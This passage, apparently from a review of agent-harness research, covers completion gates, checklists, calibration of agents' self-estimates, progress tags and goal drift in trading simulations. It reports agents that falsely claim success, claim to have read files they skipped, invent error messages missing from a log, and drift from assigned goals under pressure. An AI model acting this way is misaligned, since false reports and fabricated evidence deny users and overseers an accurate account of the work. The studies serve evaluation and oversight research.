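*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports a separate result for a similar mechanism in its harness for small models that run on a laptop. The harness warns an agent that calls the same tool five times in a row and can disable the tool if identical calls continue. The average score on 18 tasks was 0.860 with this mechanism and 0.866 without it, which is no measurable difference, but the mechanism had stepped in on only two of the tasks. In a run on another task, the agent alternated between loading two sets of instructions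 until it ran out of steps, without writing a file. The harness warned it three times but never blocked it, because no two calls in a row were identical.

### Mingbird's finish gate

Mingbird's checks at the end of a task had a clearer effect. When the agent reports that it has finished, the harness checks whether the agent has done any work, whether any existing tests pass, whether the files match the agent's summary, and whether the agent has completed its plan. It can refuse the report if a check fails, and it can also remind the agent to update its to-do list. Finally, it repeats the original task text and requires the agent to report completion a second time.

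In one run, an agent reported that it had finished a small literature review. The harness repeated the task, and in the next step the agent reported again that it had finished. The second report was more specific, naming the files the agent had written and the papers it had selected, but the agent had taken no other action between the two reports, so the files were the same.

Wang and Huang tested versions of the gate with parts switched off on 18 tasks they hadn't used to develop it. The model, gemma4:e2b, which has about 2 billion active parameters, attempted each task three times per version. The score, from 0 to 1, measures the share of required results that the agent's files contain, so it isn't a success rate.

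| What happens when the agent reports that it has finished | Average score |
|---|---|
| All checks, the to-do reminder and the repeated task text | 0.861 |
| Only the to-do reminder and the repeated task text | 0.755 |
| Only the repeated task text | 0.710 |

The full gate scored 0.152 higher than the repeated text alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.064 to 0.246. The reminder accounted for 0.045 of this difference, which could be due to chance. All three versions repeated the task text, so we can't tell whether repeating it helped. However, agents that had to reread the task and finish again still left problems that the other checks caught.

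This evidence doesn't show that refusing the agent's report was necessary, because the agent also learns something new from a refusal, such as which file is missing or which test fails. Testing a version that gives the agent the same facts but lets it finish anyway would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the refusal.

The information may help a lot. On two tasks in another set, the gate ran the same tests that determined the score. With the test check switched off, the small model's score on one of these tasks, a bug fix, fell from 1.0 to 0.571 because it left two tests failing. Each version ran only once. In a benchmark, such a check reveals part of what the agent will be scored on, but in ordinary software work developers often have tests that an agent can use.

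Wang and Huang also tested an instruction, added to the start of each task, to reread the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing. Mingbird's score fell from 0.845 to 0.801, and the scores of three other harnesses changed by −0.047, 0 and +0.054. The instruction did not significantly change the gaps between Mingbird and the others, and Wang and Huang conclude that it is no substitute for the gate.

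That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison changed the timing too, since the agent read the instruction before it began and reached the gate when it tried to stop. The other harnesses also had a more basic problem that no closing check could solve. In the main set of tasks, 31 of their 54 runs with a model of this size scored zero, and nearly all 54 stopped within two minutes.

### Items that demand evidence

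The wording of an item affects how easily an agent can skip it. Sen (2026), in *KISS Sorcar*, describes a coding assistant whose standing instructions include a six-item checklist to go through before finishing:

1. Reread every file it has changed.
2. If it has changed any code, run a specific command that looks for errors, and fix them all.
3. Compare each of the user's requirements with the result.
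4. Delete its temporary files, then list the folder to confirm that they are gone.
5. Keep working if any check fails.
6. Rethink the approach after three failed attempts at the same fix.

An earlier, vaguer version of the second item told the agent to run the "required checks". Sen reviewed 91 real tasks and found that the agent had skipped these checks in 7 of the 10 tasks that involved changing code. The new version names the command and the types of file that require it.

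A similar problem came up in research tasks, where the agent was supposed to visit a minimum number of websites and record each one in a file with a running count. A later review found that the agent had not created the file in any of four research tasks. In one of them, it claimed more than 30 sources after visiting four pages. Under the current instructions, the file is the agent's "proof of work" and a missing file is a violation.

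Sen gives no new compliance rates for either item, so we don't know how well the rewording worked. Wording that improves compliance in tests may not do so in real tasks. For another instruction, to begin every task by reading a particular project file, firmer wording improved compliance in tests, but the agent still didn't read the file in 92% of the real tasks. A further rewrite brought compliance to 100%, again in tests.

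KISS Sorcar passed 62.2% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with about 58% for Anthropic's Claude Code, both using Claude Opus 4.6. KISS Sorcar passed all five attempts on 43.8% of the tasks. Sen didn't test it without the checklist, and the two assistants differ in many other ways, so the four-point gap is weak evidence that the checklist helps.

There is still good reason to prefer items like the second one. An agent can answer "yes" to "Have you checked every requirement?" without looking at anything. Most of the compulsory reflections in Huang's experiment were empty statements of this kind. Running a command adds new text to the trajectory, such as an error message, that may contradict what the agent had concluded. The harness can also check whether the command was run without relying on the agent's report.

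| The agent can answer "yes" | The item demands evidence | What the harness can verify |
|---|---|---|
| "Have you checked the code?" | "Run this command and fix every error." | The command and its output are in the trajectory |
| "Have you consulted enough sources?" | "Record each website you visit in this file." | The file exists, and its entries match the pages the agent opened |
| "Does the login refuse a missing password field?" | "Send a request without the field and show the response." | The response is a refusal |

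KISS Sorcar's checklist items are only instructions, so the agent can still finish without the required evidence. A harness that ran the command itself, as Mingbird does with tests, wouldn't depend on the agent to comply. None of these studies tested the same items both as instructions and as checks run by the harness on the same tasks, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Evidence can also be false or too weak. In one of Wang and Huang's tests, a small model had to find three error messages in a long log and write them to a file. The harness had cut off the part of the log that contained them. The model could have recovered that part by saving the full output to a file, but instead it wrote three plausible messages that weren't in the log. Its answer would have passed a checklist item that only required the file to exist.

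## Do questions make agents less overconfident?

Asking an agent to look for bugs in finished work usually lowers its estimate of the chance that the work will succeed. Because agents tend to be very overconfident, almost any drop brings the average estimate closer to the actual success rate. It is less clear whether the lower estimates are a better guide to which results to trust. In the most detailed experiment, the questions had no effect on the work itself.

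### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It gives five of them a 90% chance of success, and three of those succeed. It gives the other five a 70% chance, and one succeeds. Its average estimate is 80% and its success rate is 40%, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) makes this comparison separately for groups of similar estimates, called bins, and averages the gaps:

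$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|c_b - s_b|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, $c_b$ is the average estimate in the bin and $s_b$ is its success rate. For the ten tasks, the ECE is $0.5 \times |0.9-0.6| + 0.5 \times |0.7-0.2| = 0.40$, where zero would mean perfect calibration.

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how often a success has a higher estimate than a failure, with ties counting as half. The four successes and six failures form 24 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 12 of them, the two are tied in 10, and the failure has the higher estimate in 2. The AUROC is $(12+5)/24 = 0.71$, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

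The table shows what happens to these measures if the estimates change and the results stay the same.

| Estimates for the ten tasks | Overconfidence (points) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| All lowered by 40 points | 0 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 40% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowered to 10% for the six failures only | 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Lowering every estimate by 40 points removes the overconfidence and most of the calibration error, but it leaves the tasks in the same order, so a developer with time to review only five of the ten would still pick the same five. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant estimate can be perfectly calibrated and still give no information about individual tasks, as in the third row. Only the change in the last row separates the failures from the successes, although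 its ECE is slightly worse than the uniform drop's.

### Estimates before and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. These are software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the patches. A separate agent built on the same model, which could read and search the code but not run or edit it, estimated the chance of success.

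Before the work, the estimating agent saw only the task and the code. Afterwards it also saw the patch, and either judged right away whether the patch was correct or looked for bugs before judging. Some of the average estimates in the table of results are calculated from the published overconfidence figures.

| Model and actual success rate | When and how the agent estimated | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
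|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After, judging correctness | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After, judging correctness | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
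| | After, judging correctness | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate is far above the actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful patches were below 30%.

For all three models, seeing the patch made the estimates slightly worse at separating successes from failures. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave it a 45% chance of success because the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a neat patch distracts from what made the task hard.

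The overconfidence is much too large to be due to chance, but the differences in AUROC are very uncertain because there were only 100 tasks and each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 of them. GPT's 95% confidence interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for estimates made before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 for those made after it. Six of the seven intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report include 0.50, so most of the models' estimates of their own success may be no better than chance at picking out the failures.

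The estimating agent might also favour patches from its own model. On 25 tasks, GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% against 72% for its own, so favouritism can't explain the general pattern.

### Losing confidence halfway

Kaddour and colleagues also had an agent estimate the chance of success when each run was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. The average estimate fell as the runs went on, which they call "cold feet". Between the first and last estimates, it dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude.

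The doubt did little to identify the runs that would fail, because average confidence in them stayed within 5 points of average confidence in the runs that would succeed. Claude's estimates fell more for successes (46 points) than for failures (38 points), and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was a partial exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

These mid-run estimates show that calibration alone can mislead. GPT's ECE was 0.19 at the 75% mark and Claude's was 0.19 at the halfway point, both lower than any they achieved by looking for bugs. These were two of the best calibration scores in the study, but the AUROCs at those points were only 0.53 and 0.52, so the models' doubt barely distinguished good runs from bad ones. Once Claude's patches were complete, its average estimate went back up to 61%.

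A larger experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), found a different trend. Ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

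The two studies used different models and tasks, but how they asked the questions may matter too. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished run to a separate agent and told it to consider signs of confusion. That instruction could easily make ordinary trial and error look like failure.

Several Sonnet models separated their successes from their failures significantly better when asked once more, at the end, to reflect on the answer they had submitted. This doesn't agree well with the other study, where estimates for finished patches were weak, so how much a final question helps probably depends on the model and on what it can see.

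Repeated estimates can also be less informative than they look. In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that the agent's stated confidence wasn't consistently more accurate than a prediction based only on the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late.

### Does looking for bugs add information?

The bug-finding prompt told the agent to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving an estimate. This lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed patches with an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%.

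Sometimes the agent looking for bugs found a real fault. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier in its search results. An agent judging whether the patch was correct gave this small, tidy change an 85% chance. The agent looking for bugs followed the code further, noticed that a later function would drop the identifier from the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

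To see whether this was typical, Kaddour and colleagues separately measured how far the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates for successful and failed patches. If the prompt helps the agent find faults, estimates should fall further for failed patches than for successful ones. If it only makes the agent more pessimistic, both should fall by the same amount, as in the second row of the ten-task example.

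| Model | Drop for successful patches (points) | Drop for failed patches (points) | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.09 |

GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount whether or not the patch failed. Claude's and Gemini's fell more for failed patches, which suggests their revised estimates reflected some new information, but neither difference is statistically significant.

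A developer can produce a shift like GPT's without another question. Platt scaling converts an estimate $s$ into a new probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha s+\beta)}}$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit past tasks with known results. Fitting them reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary estimates to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from looking for bugs. But it can't improve discrimination, because the tasks stay in the same order as long as $\alpha$ is positive. When the original estimates contain little information, the fitted curve gives nearly every task the average success rate.

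Taking the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the work also improved its ECE, to 0.32, almost as good as when it looked for bugs. The AUROC was 0.57, so this improvement too came mostly from pessimism.

Searching for bugs took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per task, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for judging correctness. Some of the benefit for Claude and Gemini may therefore come from reading more code rather than from the word "bugs". A fairer comparison would give the correctness review as many steps as the bug search.

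None of these questions improved the software, because the patches were already complete and the estimating agents couldn't edit them. GPT's success rate was 35% whether the average estimate was 73% or 61%. A lower estimate could lead to a better result only if someone then sent the patch back, tested it, or rejected it.

### When lower confidence changes a decision

A uniform drop in confidence can still be useful if the agent decides whether to attempt a task. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. To maximise its expected profit, an agent should accept a contract when it thinks its chance of success is above 50%.

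All the models stayed overconfident, even after seeing their own failures. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and its profit rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve. The model already had some ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones, and it used that ability once it became more cautious. The models learned from results, so it's unclear whether a question such as "Could you fail?" would have the same effect.

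### Checking the least certain claim

Asking an agent how confident it is can improve its work if the agent has to act on its reply. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had Gemini models draft an answer, list two to four claims the answer depended on, and give each claim a probability. The model then rechecked the least certain claim and changed its answer only if it found a definite error.

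On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose for all four models, by 1.0 to 5.0 percentage points. Overconfidence fell by 11 to 21 points. Most of that fall must have come from lower stated confidence, since accuracy gains account for at most 5 points of it.

The prompt was almost certain to lower the model's confidence. It required the model to multiply the probabilities of its claims, so three claims at 80%, 75% and 80% gave a final confidence of 48%. It also capped confidence at 80% if any claim was unverified. These rules reduce overconfidence on a hard exam even if the check provides no new information.

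Bui also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. With the new prompt, Gemini 4.0 Argon's score improved from 0.438 to 0.344. This is still worse than the 0.249 it would have scored by always estimating 46.6%, its accuracy with that prompt.

Argon's success rate on 113 coding tasks rose from 58.4% to 66.4% when the agent listed and checked its claims. But a comparison on 30 tasks suggests that the probabilities contributed little, because saving work regularly and reviewing the changes before submission produced five of the six extra successes on their own.

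In Bui's other experiments, when a user complained about a patch without naming a failing case, the models lost about as much confidence in requirements that the patch met as in those it didn't. They then reversed a correct judgment on 12.2% of the requirements it met. When the models recorded their claims and confidence before reading the complaint, and followed a rule for using that record, they reversed a correct judgment on only 0.02%.

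The rule itself probably explains much of this result, because it instructed the model to keep well-supported work and ask for details when a complaint was vague. On exam questions where half the user's hints were valid, Bui scored each model by averaging the share of mistaken hints it resisted and the share of valid hints it accepted. The full method scored 63.0% to 79.0% across four models, only 0.2 to 3.0 points more than a simple instruction to keep its answer unless the user gave new evidence.

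### Reports of success that are false

An agent can be overconfident without stating its confidence as a number. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task but the state of the system shows that it hasn't.

Advani examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by eight models, of which 1,730 failed. The agent falsely reported success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the system. Other differences between the tasks may explain that gap. The share of failures falsely reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

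Advani then gave other models the full record of a run and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The checklist version of the prompt told them to check five things first, including whether the tool calls had succeeded and whether the actions matched the request. Another version had them go through the run turn by turn, and a third removed the agent's closing message. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from real ones.

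| Model judging the run | Plain question | Checklist | Turn by turn | Closing message removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The checklist made no consistent difference. The test had roughly 100 runs of each kind, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, and most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Advani also tried a neutral wording, a terse one ("Task complete?") and a sceptical one, which warned that agents sometimes claim to have finished without taking the required actions. Advani gives no separate scores for these wordings but reports that no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65.

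The checklist seemed to affect scores more on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps such as email and shopping, but those scores don't show whether it helped either judging model detect failure. The checklist stated that an agent can't change anything by only reading data. When it replaced the plain question, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.394 to 0.537 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.368 to 0.274. But the test compared false reports of success with honest reports of failure, so every run had failed, and a judge that correctly answered "no" each time with equal confidence would score only 0.50.

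The records did contain signs of false success. A simple classifier, trained on word patterns in runs with known results, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged 10% of runs for review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judging model. About half of the runs it flagged were not false successes, and it did much worse when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, without new examples.

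Newer agents still misreport their work, even when the user asks what they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, sets of files to review and asked them to state the scope of their review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that it hadn't.

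Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates may not hold for ordinary tasks.

Passing tests doesn't rule out a false report either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done", but had put the changes on a different branch from the one the user's request depended on. A closing check like those in the previous section would catch this only if it covered the right branch.

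### Progress reports

Some harnesses use the agent's own reports to decide whether a run should continue. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested such reports by requiring agents in τ²-bench to end each message to the customer with a tag. The tag showed whether the agent was gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or was done. The researchers compared the tags with the state of the simulated system.

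Four of the eleven models that attempted all the telecom tasks usually left the tag out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose an acceptable tag more than 90% of the time before acting and more than 87% after finishing, but only 6% to 12% in between.

Most of the mid-task errors did not show overconfidence. When the five models that did worst at this stage chose a wrong tag, 82% to 90% of the time it was one for an earlier stage, and otherwise they declared the task complete too soon. An agent that has made one repair and is about to try another might reasonably call itself "ready", although the instructions reserved that tag for agents that hadn't changed anything yet.

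GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness, often marking finished tasks as unfinished. A formatting error made all its tags invalid, but if that error is ignored, it was right at every mid-task checkpoint and at only 48.1% of checkpoints after completion. Its wrong tags again named an earlier stage. A question designed to make agents more cautious about finishing could make this kind of error more common.

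Wang and colleagues also used scripted tasks to test ways to improve the reports. A reminder at the end of the prompt raised the share of correct reports by at most 9.3 percentage points. This closed only a small part of the gap between reports during the task and reports at the end, which were 29 to 89 points more accurate for six of seven models.

Agents' reports could also change without any change in their progress. When the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some of these reports may have referred only to the agent's own part of the task, but a harness that interpreted the tag literally would end the task too early.

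Agents also completed fewer tasks when they had to report their status and the harness used the report to decide when to stop. Their success rate was 13.0 percentage points lower than when the harness stopped once they made no further tool calls (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4). Of the runs with reports, 22.7% stopped because the status tag was missing, and only 1.6% stopped because the agent claimed completion too early. The two setups also used different instructions, so either the instructions or the stopping rule could have caused the drop.

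### Do models know how confident they are?

Questions can produce useful estimates only if the model has some information about its own uncertainty. Ackerman (2025) tested for this in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* without asking models to state their confidence as a number. In the Delegate Game, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it had seen. If the model knew which answers it was unsure of, it should have passed more of those questions to the teammate.

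Many of the models did so, but only slightly. Ackerman compared each decision with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as subject and length. The partial correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, never exceeded 0.3.

Part of the problem is that a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Ackerman therefore also measured how the decisions correlated with how widely the model had spread its probability over the answer options in the earlier test. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The models seem to have some access to their uncertainty but make limited use of it.

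The models often relied at least as much on how hard a question looked. Several models passed on more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its teammate well enough for the pair to beat the better of the two working alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two of the question sets.

In a second game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said. After allowing for answers that would have changed anyway, even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. The tests used single questions and models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may understate what current agents can do.

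A model's internal activity also appears to contain information about whether it can correct a wrong answer. The 2026 paper *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* trained classifiers on the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, recorded while the model judged its own answers. On a separate set of easily recognised wrong answers, the classifiers predicted with an AUROC of 0.82 whether the model's correction would succeed.

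Prompting seems to recover only part of this information. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence and found that all three produced overconfident estimates. It recommends using the estimates to rank results, and adjusting them against known outcomes before treating them as probabilities.

Training can improve both ranking and calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent for estimates that matched its results. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, its AUROC rose from 0.518 to 0.795 and its ECE fell from 0.452 to 0.146. In the 10% of cases where the trained agent was most confident, it succeeded 36.9% of the time, compared with 7.4% overall.

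## Do questions and reminders keep an agent on its goal?

Stating an agent's goal more forcefully at the start of a run has greatly reduced goal drift in some models. Reminders during a run have had smaller effects, and few experiments have measured them well. Nearly all of this research tests statements, such as "Your goal is to maximise profits", and none of it compares a reminder with a question that asks the agent to restate or check its goal.

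### Measuring drift in a trading simulation

An agent may describe its goal correctly while working towards something else, so a good measure of drift has to look at its actions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built a simulation in which the agent manages a fictional firm's share portfolio. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, assigns one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent sees new prices and can buy and sell. Some stocks serve the assigned goal and the rest serve a competing one, such as maximising profit.

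The agent then comes under pressure to change its goal, though no message directly tells it to. News articles report that rival funds are earning more, and clients email to complain about poor returns. Once the agent has started to drift from its goal, it also receives articles that praise its new strategy.

Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run without the pressure. Their first score measures wrong actions. If $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that serve its assigned goal, then

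$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{run}})$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline run and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2.

The second score measures failures to correct. It applies when the agent first has to pursue a temporary goal, such as making profits until the firm manages $5 billion, and then return to cutting emissions. By that point it owns many high-emission stocks, which its instructions tell it to sell. If $\psi$ is the share of the portfolio still in those stocks at the end, then

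$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_{\text{run}} - \psi_{\text{baseline}})$$

An agent that puts all its new money into low-emission stocks but never sells the old ones does well on the first score and badly on the second.

### A stronger statement of the goal

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. When a stronger prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the competing one, drift fell significantly, to almost nothing, for all four models and both goals. It fell by a larger proportion in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o than in the two smaller models.

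The stronger prompt repeats the goal and also specifies what the agent should do when clients object. A fund manager told only to maximise profit might reasonably worry about angry clients, so some of the drift under the first prompt may have come from an incomplete instruction. A reminder in the same words wouldn't fix that.

The stronger prompt wasn't enough when the agent had to return from a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing a temporary goal for only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had an actions score above zero in 240 such runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens of text, and it only occasionally kept stocks it should have sold. Every model drifted more by failing to sell stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

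To find the cause of drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the system prompt explains little of it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue their own earlier pattern of behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. If the explanation is right, a late reminder has to counteract many earlier actions that went against the goal, which is harder than making up for the distance from the original instruction.

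### Newer models and inherited histories

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The agent had a strongly worded prompt and had to maximise profit through 30 quarters of pressure. The newer models showed almost no drift. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

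The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. Their instructions still gave the original goal, but the record they inherited was full of the older model's trades. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the inherited run included 32 quarters of a temporary goal.

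In that last test, most models bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. They could identify their goal, so they would probably have answered "What is your goal?" correctly and still left the portfolio as it was. "Which of your current holdings don't serve your goal?" might be a better question, because it points to the mistake they hadn't corrected. Menon and colleagues didn't test either question.

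A clearer instruction, which stated that the budget included the stocks the agent already held, helped GPT-5-mini recover consistently, which it had not done without the instruction. Most other models changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more.

Inherited drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while being pressured to treat the sickest first. Almost every model that took over a drifted run in this test recovered, and only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. In the trading test under pressure, all the models inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different history might have changed the results.

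On ordinary tasks, the newest agents seem to keep to their goal for a long time. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from written specifications, which took about 1,000 model calls per game. A model then reviewed a sample of each agent's steps and rated 96.1% of Kimi K3's, 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and all of GPT-6 Astra's as serving the task. Most of Kimi K3's violations were procedural, such as starting to code when it was only supposed to plan.

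Near the end of the largest projects, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4%. Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal, and it typically came from additions approved after the agent wrote the plan. In those cases, reminding the agent of its original plan could have done harm.

Nobody pushed these agents towards a competing goal, so the results don't show how well they resist such pressure. Agents can also work on the right thing and still do it badly. The best agent's games scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether they met the specification. The agents drifted so little that reminders of the overall goal could hardly have raised that score much.

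### Reminders at turns 4 and 7

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) added reminders to conversations from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The tested models played customers, each with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard, and a separate agent handled their requests. The software restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7.

At each turn $t$, the researchers measured the divergence between the model's probabilities for the next token, $q_t$, and those of GPT-4.1, $p_t$, given the same conversation:

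$$D_t = D_{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

Another model, OpenAI's o1, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's profile, goal and situation.

| Model playing the customer | Divergence, without → with reminders | Judged quality, without → with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 (−7%) | 2.84 → 3.30 (+16%) |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 (−6%) | 2.86 → 3.38 (+18%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 (−12%) | 2.69 → 3.42 (+27%) |

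Judged quality is the more useful measure, since a model can differ from GPT-4.1 without being wrong. It rose for all three models, but the size of the gain is uncertain because a second table in the paper gives different scores for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.1 without reminders and 4.6 with them. Dongre and colleagues don't explain why the tables differ.

They also argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. To estimate that level, they fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

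$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

If $b$ is negative, divergence tends to fall after a turn where it is high. The average change in divergence is zero at $D^* = -a/b$, which Dongre and colleagues treat as the level where drift settles. With reminders, this level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. Dongre and colleagues nevertheless describe the downward shift as consistent.

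A negative slope $b$ is weak evidence that something pulls the model back towards its goal. If divergence varied at random around a fixed average, a turn with unusually high divergence would usually come before a lower one, and $b$ would be about −1. Llama 3.1 70B's slopes were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. Under this equation, divergence settles only if $b$ is between −2 and 0. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, $b$ was −2.44, which taken literally would mean that divergence swings more and more widely.

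The simpler observation, that divergence didn't keep growing over the few turns the researchers tested, is better supported, though it is weak evidence about an agent that takes hundreds of steps. The reminders did improve the replies, which is a real benefit. But since the replies weren't getting steadily worse, this doesn't show that reminders can stop an agent from gradually departing from its goal.

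### Rules that fade in coding sessions

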